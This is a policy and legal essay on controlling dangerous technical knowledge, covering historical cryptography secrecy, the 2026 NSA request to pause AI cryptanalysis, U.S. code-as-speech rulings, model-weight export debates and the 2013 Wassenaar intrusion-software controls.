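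By 1974, IBM's engineers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how small changes in a message affect the scrambled result, and they designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained 20 years later that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because the technique worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if it were published. Eli Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990.

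| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by others | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years, 10 months |
| RSA | November 1973 (Cocks) | August 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years, 9 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 (IBM) | 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | About 16 years |

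These intervals show how long the secrets lasted, but they are weak evidence of how useful the secrets were. GCHQ made little use of public-key cryptography in those years, partly because the calculations were too demanding for the equipment of the time. The secrecy also did not hold back the academics, who did not know that GCHQ had anything to hide.

What outsiders were working on partly explains the difference between IBM and GCHQ. Diffie, Hellman and Merkle were all looking for a way to exchange keys in public, and Merkle had started on his own as a student in 1974. But few civilians in the 1970s had the skill or the motive to study attacks on modern ciphers, and IBM, which had much of the civilian expertise, agreed to stay silent.

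Four examples are too few to give a typical figure. They also leave out any discovery that an agency still keeps secret, so secrecy probably lasts longer than these cases suggest.

### A license to publish flu research

The Dutch government applied export control directly to a scientific manuscript. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had independently reached a similar result. That December, a US advisory board, which could only make recommendations, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without the methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board recommended full publication.

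The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his revised paper to *Science*, because European Union rules cover technology related to certain dangerous viruses. Fouchier thought the demand illegitimate and at first said he would publish without a license. He eventually applied under protest and received the license within days, in late April. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

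Erasmus challenged the requirement anyway, because it could apply to later papers. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. It held that the paper did not qualify for the exemption for basic scientific research, because the work had a practical aim, or for the exemption for information in the public domain, because the paper contained new results. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a license to publish.

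If a government listed a training technique, the district court's reasoning would create a problem for AI researchers. Authors outside the United States would probably rely on the public domain exemption, but a new method enters the public domain only when someone publishes it, and publishing it would require a license. American rules avoid this problem by exempting manuscripts on their way to publication. Because the appeals court annulled the Dutch judgment, it is uncertain whether European law follows the district court's reasoning.

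The license itself caused hardly any delay, but a voluntary pause had more effect. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they extended the pause to about a year. Their field was small and depended on public grants and specially secured laboratories, so a scientist who ignored the agreement would have had trouble continuing unnoticed.

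### The NSA's request in 2026

In 2026 AI companies were in a similar position, because only a few of them had models that could find new weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on the news site Axios on December 6, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing center that they were making much faster progress on the relevant mathematics than expected. The conversations had begun in the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three had paused.

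A Reuters report from the same day is more definite. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that all three companies had paused research at the NSA's request, according to the version carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred the reporters to a public statement.

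That statement does not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They described no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also defended this kind of testing as best practice and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

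The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping the companies protect their staff and technology from foreign spies who were targeting them. In the quoted parts of the statement, the agency does not deny that it asked for a pause in cryptography research.

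These accounts do not necessarily conflict. The NSA could have asked for a pause in one sensitive subject while believing that it was not slowing AI in general. The companies could have stopped looking for new weaknesses while they dealt with those they had found. Reuters and Axios agree that the government made a request, and the main uncertainty is how fully each company complied. Anthropic published papers about another type of encryption on November 30, during its reported pause. It may have finished that research earlier, or the pause may not have covered it.

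It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that the NSA had a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company may hesitate to refuse a request from an agency that can affect its next product, whereas a professor who ignored the voluntary review of the 1980s had much less to lose.

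The NSA was also considering wider restrictions. Under the proposals Geo News describes, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant codebreaking result first. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how many companies they would cover.

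Clearances would be a heavy burden on companies that employ experts from around the world. They would have to seek exemptions or limit the research to American staff. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

### Arguments over the pause

The best-known critic of slowing the research is Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and accepts that researchers may need to withhold a dangerous discovery while others assess it and prepare a defense. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method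 because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies.

Goldwasser has expertise in the subject but also a commercial interest, because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Others without that interest make similar arguments. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and the government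 more exposed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He treated encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it, so his support may not extend to other kinds of AI research.

Both sides want people to replace the vulnerable encryption before an attacker can exploit it, but they disagree about whether a pause helps. If nobody but the three companies could find such weaknesses, a pause would reduce the number of dangerous results that spies could steal during the changeover. If a foreign laboratory is close behind, a pause mainly delays the defenders. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those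 figures, the pause had already used up about two thirds of the lead.

That comparison is rough, because the lag in general ability may differ from the lag in cryptography, and the American companies made their discoveries with models they had not released. Still, 90 days from early December is early March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and in their critical systems sooner. Many other organizations will take longer, so a pause that gained only three months would end well before most of them were ready.

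Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The confirmation doesn't reveal the method, but rival researchers can learn from it that there is something to find. Ellis's proof that public-key encryption was possible had a similar effect inside GCHQ, where it gave Cocks a problem to solve.

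Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is another reason to doubt that such secrets can last. In their statement, the companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate an interval like those in the table. But both made their discoveries within a few months, whereas Diffie and Hellman published almost seven years after Ellis.

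### A few laboratories or a whole field

A simple model shows how much the number of capable groups matters. Suppose that several groups are looking for the same discovery, and that each has the same constant chance of finding it in any given month. The average wait until somebody succeeds is

average wait = average time for one group working alone ÷ number of groups

If one group would need ten years on average to make a discovery, five groups would make it in two years on average. If three of the five stopped, the average wait would rise to five years, a delay of three years. With 50 groups, the average wait would be 73 days. If three of those stopped, it would rise to about 78 days, a delay of only five days.

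In practice, groups are not equally capable. The three companies probably have a much better chance than most of their rivals, so a pause by them is more valuable than a pause by three average groups. That value falls as others catch up, because each new model of similar ability adds another group to the search. In 2026, the NSA was able to ask three companies to stop because the work needed models that hardly anyone else had. If Chinese companies release comparable models that anyone can download, the agency will have no practical way to ask everyone who could use them.

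Label-free training resembles the case with 50 groups. Zuo et al., Zhao et al. and Wen et al. each published a different method between April and June 2025. A request to the leading companies would not have prevented this research, because much of it took place elsewhere. A technique that works only in very large training runs is closer to the case with five groups, because few laboratories can afford to discover or test it.

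Leading companies also have more reason to cooperate than academics. They already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, while a professor's career depends on publishing. The companies run experiments on their own servers, so an agency with permission to inspect the records could check whether they were complying with a pause.

That willingness may not extend to training techniques. Finding weaknesses in encryption is a small part of an AI company's business, and a company can suspend it while continuing to improve and sell its models. Better training methods make those models competitive, so a company that stopped developing or using one would risk falling behind rivals that had not agreed to stop.

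## Court rulings on code, research and free speech

A company or professor can refuse a government request not to publish, and the government would then have to issue an order. In the United States, that order would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No court appears to have decided whether the government may restrict a method of training AI. The closest rulings are about an article on the hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, software for unlocking DVDs and files for printing guns.

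### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, through a court order or a rule that requires permission first. American judges distrust it more than punishment afterward. The public never sees what a censor has blocked, and people who need a license may avoid saying anything that could annoy the official who grants it. The government rarely overcomes this distrust. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

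For other restrictions on speech, the outcome depends largely on how closely a court examines the law. Strict scrutiny generally applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must prove that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would achieve its aim, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law is aimed at something else and burdens speech only as a side effect. Laws often survive this test, which requires an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

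A ban on explaining how to remove a chatbot's safeguards would probably face strict scrutiny, because it restricts speech based on its subject. A ban on distributing software that removes them might face only intermediate scrutiny, if the government could show that the ban was aimed at what the software does. If a court decided that the software was not speech, the First Amendment would not apply.

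### The hydrogen bomb and "born secret" information

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked from interviews and public sources. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets it ask a judge to forbid the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. The act kept a rule from the 1946 act that such data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it.

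Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on March 26. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. In September, while an appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

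The order had lasted about six months, and no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Warren's ruling is still the best precedent for a government trying to stop someone from publishing a technique. But he relied on a law about one kind of weapon and on a harm that was easy to identify. Most training methods have many harmless uses, so the government would struggle to show that publishing one would cause a particular disaster.

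### Encryption code in print and on disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether its export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several encryption programs. The department said they did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classed the disk as a munition.

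Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled against him. Richey assumed that the code was speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because officials objected to what the code could do in a computer, not to any idea it expressed. He declined to second-guess the government's view of what national security required. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over regulating most encryption exports, and the case ended without a higher court ruling on the speech question.

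Daniel Bernstein did better in California. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to protest export rules that covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short string of fixed length. He thought this distinction absurd, because a little extra code could turn a hash function into an encryption method. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him that he needed a license for the code, for a paper explaining the method and for instructions in English. After he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper.

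In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held 2–1 that the export license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which left them almost unlimited discretion.

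The rules also lacked three safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when people need a license to speak: a short and fixed deadline for a decision, prompt court review, and a duty on the censor to go to court and prove its case. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The government argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech. Language models now turn ordinary English into working programs, which makes her answer more relevant. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption code was closer to a tool than to speech, because most people who receive it want to use it and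 few can read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him, but not ask the court to strike them down for everyone.

Fletcher emphasized that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. But she warned that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, would seem to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment."

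On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and an order by Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Judges still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but none has to follow it. Of the encryption rulings, hers would have most helped researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit's territory.

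Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998, but in 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. They chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard. *Junger v. Daley* still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

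### DVDs and printed guns

Courts can treat code as speech and still uphold restrictions on it. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal copyright law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated both source code and object code, the machine-readable form, as speech when one programmer shares them with another. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against Corley, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not anything the code expressed.

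A longer dispute began in 2013, when Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department told the company to take them down under the arms export rules. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, but did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The federal government settled in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to give anyone in the state who lacked a manufacturer's license digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun.

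The Third Circuit ruled on the New Jersey law on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment covers some code but not purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while running a program often is not. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank is not speech even though it can teach someone how to rob one.

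Krause told judges to consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is sending it to whom, what its purpose is, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed had not given the court enough facts to answer these questions. Its complaint did not make clear which files could program a printer. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, but it had declined, so it lost without the court ruling on whether gun files are speech.

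The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue to the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider a program's function. Under *Junger*, they say, a court treats code that communicates as speech and then considers its function when it examines the government's reasons. Under Krause's test, a court can end the case based on function before the government has to give any reasons. A federal judge in Florida adopted her test within about two weeks.

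The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided when code counts as speech. New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), but the justices asked for a response, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. The state filed its response on November 25. In early December, the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

### A paper about a training technique

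Research papers have the strongest protection. The State Department did not restrict the book in Karn's case, dropped its claim to Bernstein's paper and took no action against the printed source code of PGP. Even Nelson's dissent relied on the fact that the rules did not restrict printed articles. A license requirement for papers on fine-tuning would be a prior restraint on scientific ideas, and to justify it the government would probably need evidence of a harm as grave and specific as the one in the *Progressive* case.

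The export regulations do not currently require such a license, because they exempt published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security could narrow that exemption, as it did for gun files. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the exemption for published software as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. Removing the exemption for training techniques would invite the constitutional challenge that it now helps the bureau avoid.

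People who have promised secrecy have less free-speech protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review before publishing them, even though his book contained no classified information. The security clearances that the NSA was considering in 2026 could therefore give the government more power over a company's researchers than a general law could, but only over those who accepted a clearance.

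The First Amendment restricts only American governments, so a researcher in Amsterdam or Beijing has to rely on local law. The Dutch courts never settled whether Fouchier needed a license to publish his flu paper.

### Source code for training

Under *Junger*, the First Amendment would protect a training script written as source code. Under Krause's test, protection would depend on the circumstances. A researcher who posts a script beside a paper so that others can check the results has a good claim, stronger than that of a company that sells the same script as part of an automated service whose customers never look at the code.

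If the script is protected, the government would argue for intermediate scrutiny, as in *Karn* and *Corley*, because it objects to what the script does. It could easily cite national security, which courts accept as an important interest. It would have more trouble showing that the rule would work and would not restrict much more speech than necessary. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will directly and materially reduce it. A ban on a script achieves little if the paper describing the method is still public.

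A law against training techniques would also be hard to define. Krause rejected the complaint that New Jersey's law was too vague, because it covered a narrow class of files that can program a printer to make a gun. A law against code that "may be used" to remove a model's safeguards would cover almost every fine-tuning script. A law covering only people who intend to remove safeguards would be easier to defend but would not apply to most published code.

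A licensing system for published scripts would also need the safeguards that Fletcher found missing. The Export Control Reform Act still exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary process for challenging a federal agency in court, so a system built on that law could have the same defect as the one Bernstein challenged.

A government can win in court and still fail to contain code. By the time the Second Circuit upheld the order against Corley, people had copied the DVD program to many other websites and printed it on T-shirts. The order stopped Corley from posting the program, but people could still find it elsewhere.

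### Model weights

In 2024, the Commerce Department asked for comments on models whose weights anyone can download. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a joint response with other civil-liberties groups and prominent academics. The signers cited the rulings that treat source code as speech and warned that export controls on publishing weights could violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue."

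Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that those rulings do not extend to weights, because people use source code to explain ideas to each other but use weights almost entirely to make a computer do something. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a toy model, but even an expert sees only a list of numbers in its weights. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone released weights to protest AI regulation, for example, the First Amendment would apply, although the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

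One could reply that weights are scientific data, which researchers also cannot read without a computer. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run a model rather than to describe anything. Krause's opinion supports this answer. She rejected the idea that all information counts as speech and compared the gun files to navigational charts, which courts have treated as products because people rely on them as tools.

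*Corley* is less helpful to Rozenshtein, because the Second Circuit extended protection to object code that programmers share with each other, even though object code, like model weights, is nearly unreadable. A researcher who sends weights to a colleague to study how the model works would have a better claim to protection than a company that releases them for customers to run.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that represented Bernstein, argues more broadly that freedom of expression requires access to AI tools, so restrictions on models raise the same concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. This argument is about the rights of people who use models to write, research and speak. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have such rights, but points out that most of them reach models through a company's website and never need the weights. His answer applies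 only if the government doesn't restrict online access as well.

No court appears to have ruled on weights, or on any AI export control in 2026. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order restricting two of Anthropic's models. According to the summary in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims that the government exceeded its powers under existing laws. Courts often prefer to decide cases on statutory rather than constitutional grounds when they can, so even a ruling for Legion might leave the free speech question open.

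Rozenshtein's view seems more likely to prevail for large commercial models, whose weights people download to run them. If so, the government has more constitutional freedom to control weights than to control the published methods that produced them.

### Private help for a foreign client

Advice to a client is speech too, and it does not lose protection just because the client is foreign. Fletcher noted that the right belongs to the speaker, not to the listener abroad. But courts have given the government more power to restrict private technical help than to restrict publication.

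In the 1970s Edler Industries, a California aerospace company, without an export license, helped a French firm with a tape-wrapping method for making rocket and missile parts. The Ninth Circuit held in 1978 that the government could require a license, but it read the law to cover only information that related directly and significantly to an item on the munitions list. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The court ordered a new trial under that standard.

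In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist organizations, even on peaceful methods such as using international law. The Court applied a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny, and the government still won by six votes to three. The law restricted only help that people gave to a listed group or coordinated with it, so they could still say whatever they liked on their own, including in support of the group.

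An engineer who fine-tuned a model for a foreign military intelligence service would therefore have a weak free speech defense. The defense would be stronger for a consultant who taught the same method to a foreign hospital, or perhaps to a commercial AI laboratory with no known military customers. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the dangers of terrorism in *Holder*, and nobody knows whether it would defer as much to officials trying to slow an economic rival.

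Prosecutors have won cases against people for sharing technical know-how. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing data from an Air Force drone project with two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, and the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2011. Prosecutors had plenty of evidence because Roth was working under a military contract and the university's export control officer had warned him. A consultant who explained a training technique over a private video call might leave almost no evidence.

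## The 2013 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require export licenses for "technology", meaning private know-how, for developing intrusion software, which criminals, police forces and spies use to break into phones and computers. This is the closest precedent for controlling a training technique, because it covers the knowledge needed to make a program but not the program itself.

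### Spyware for governments

The rules grew out of a human rights campaign. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them tools for censorship and surveillance. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), filed jointly with Human Rights Watch, the EFF and three other groups, cited press reports that a British company offered spyware to Egypt, foreign firms helped Libyan spies and an Italian firm supplied Syria.

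FinSpy, spyware made by the FinFisher group in Munich, lets its operator locate a phone's owner, record calls and chats, and copy all the data on the device, according to the ECCHR, a human rights law center in Berlin. The center says that imprisonment and torture often follow digital surveillance in countries such as Syria and Bahrain.

Campaigners had already tried the courts. In 2012 French judges opened an inquiry into Amesys, a company accused of supplying the Libyan government, and Cisco faced a lawsuit in the United States over equipment it had sold to China. Anderson and the groups thought these cases had attracted plenty of publicity but done less to hold the companies to account. Requiring an export license would let officials examine a sale beforehand, and selling without one would be a clear offense. The United States had used trade law this way since 2010, when it prohibited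 exports to Iran of technology for monitoring or restricting speech.

### What the text covered

France and the United Kingdom proposed the new controls, according to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019). The members also added controls on systems that monitor traffic on national internet networks, and these controls were much less controversial.

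The rules define intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs outside instructions. FinSpy fits this definition, but so do many exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Security researchers write exploits, which may be only a few lines long, to prove that a flaw is real.

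The members did not put intrusion software itself on the control list. They listed three related things:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software specially designed for the same purposes
- technology for the development of intrusion software

The server software that installs FinSpy on a target's phone and sends it commands would fall under the second entry, but the copy on the phone would need no license. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, which draws on conversations with some of the drafters, explains that controlling the malicious software itself would have slowed down antivirus companies and researchers, who constantly send each other samples.

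The third entry was unusual because export rules normally cover technology only if it is "required" for an item on the control list, and intrusion software is not on the list. The entry therefore controls the know-how for making something that anyone may export. The version now in American law also omits the word "required", which appeared in an earlier draft. An AI rule that followed this pattern would require a license for unpublished advice on how to make a model without safeguards, but not for exporting the model itself.

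### Reporting a flaw to a foreign company

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's web browser. To confirm that an attacker could use the flaw, the researcher has to build an exploit "reliable enough to be dangerous", in the words of *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, a blog post by a security researcher in Switzerland. Modern browsers shuffle their code in memory so that attackers cannot predict where it is. The exploit counts as intrusion software, even though it steals nothing, because it has to get around this protection and make the browser run the researcher's own instructions, perhaps to open the calculator.

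Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to report a browser exploit to the German company that makes the browser. Under the 2013 text, the exploit itself would need no license. But the company also needs to know how it works, including which mistake in the code it uses, how it gets around the memory protection and whether other routes exist. That explanation is information for developing intrusion software. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) read the entry on such technology to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", so the researcher would have needed a license to email the explanation to Germany. Posting it on a public website, where attackers could also read it, would have needed no license, because published information is exempt.

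The table follows the researcher's options under that proposal and under the rule the United States eventually adopted.

| What the researcher in Boston does | 2015 American proposal | American rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the exploit alone to the German company | No license | No license |
| Sends the company an unpublished explanation | License | No license |
| Sends the explanation to an independent researcher in Germany | License | No license |
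| Sends the explanation to an independent researcher in China | License | License |
| Posts the explanation on a public website | No license | No license |

The first row is uncertain if the researcher sends the exploit as source code. The code reveals much of the technique, so an official could treat it as technology. The same problem would arise with an AI training script.

A researcher trying to obey the law could get different answers from a regulator, a campaign group and a contest organizer. Privacy International, which supported the controls, read them differently from BIS. It reported that exploits and vulnerability reports would fall outside the rules, which covered only items specially designed for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software. It also pointed out that most countries had not defined "specially designed". HP, which ran hacking contests, took the opposite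 view of exploits. Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* reports that the organizers told contestants to consult lawyers because "exploits are export controlled items".

### The American proposal and its critics

The European Union applied the new entries from December 31, 2014. The United States normally asks companies for their views before adopting changes to the Wassenaar lists, and it published a draft rule on May 20, 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. The usual license exceptions would not have applied, apart from some for exports to the US government or on its behalf.

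BIS planned to treat some license applications favorably, including those for most foreign branches of American companies and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would normally have refused a license for any product that contained or supported a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Officials could have asked to see the product's source code. The bureau admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and it asked companies whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research.

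BIS had received more than 260 comments by the end of the 60-day comment period, according to *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016). Assistant Secretary of Commerce Kevin Wolf told Congress that "virtually all of them" were negative. Some commenters thought that nobody could implement the Wassenaar text without seriously harming computer security. Others supported its purpose but wanted exceptions and better definitions. BIS published answers to 32 frequently asked questions, which drew further objections.

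The most detailed technical criticism predates the American draft. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued that the definition confused a technique with one of its possible uses. Antivirus programs, operating systems and remote management tools all change the normal execution path of other programs. Microsoft's Detours library exists to do this, and engineers use it to repair running software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in much the same way.

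Detours is one of their weaker examples, because the definition also requires that someone designed the software to avoid detection or defeat protections, and Detours was not obviously made for either purpose. The criticism is stronger for tools that generate exploits automatically. Researchers use these tools to find which flaws an attacker could exploit, so that programmers can fix the worst ones first. Such a tool must defeat protections to be useful, and it does the same thing for an attacker as for a defender.

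Bratus and colleagues argue that leaving finished exploits uncontrolled helped researchers less than the drafters expected, because researchers mainly need to exchange the methods and tools that produce exploits. If training techniques were controlled in the same way, AI researchers who study how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards could share the altered model but would need permission to explain how they altered it.

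Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data it did not create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user. Their definition depends on what spyware does to its victim rather than on how it gets into the computer. It would cover FinSpy and exclude an exploit that only opens the calculator. But it would also exclude software that breaks into a computer to destroy data, which the 2013 definition covers.

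In the blog post, the researcher in Switzerland opposes the controls on political grounds, arguing that vague rules on common behavior give officials power over individuals even if nobody is ever prosecuted. In an invented example, a young researcher reports browser flaws to an American company. His country's intelligence service tells him that he has been breaking export law, but offers to approve future reports if it can use each exploit for three months first. The offer resembles the key recovery condition that the United States attached to some encryption exports in the 1990s.

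More than a hundred members of Congress wrote to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, asking her to stop the rule and warning that it could impede research and endanger national security. On March 1, 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told companies and trade groups that the United States would try to change the international text. Hall, writing two weeks later, reports that the United States had asked the other members to remove the technology entry, while Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe a broader request to delete all the intrusion software controls. Either way, the American government had decided that it could not apply the control on know-how as written.

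### The rights groups' answer

Several groups that worried about the 2015 draft still wanted controls on spyware. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* criticized the draft for lacking clear protection for research. Anderson and the groups agreed with this criticism and remembered the encryption controls of the 1990s, but they thought BIS could write a narrower rule.

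They had new evidence because someone had leaked a large set of documents from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, in July 2015, two weeks before their submission. Its customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, and it had also sold to Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions. Companies that sold to such customers had little reason to stop voluntarily.

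Anderson and the groups recommended applying the technology control only to transfers made to governments or for military or police purposes. They also recommended that BIS exempt widely available software, issue broad licenses for companies that test their own networks, explain how exporters should check their customers, and revise the rule if it proved too broad or too narrow. Under this plan, a researcher could explain an exploit to a foreign colleague without a license, but a company would need one to teach the same method to a foreign police force.

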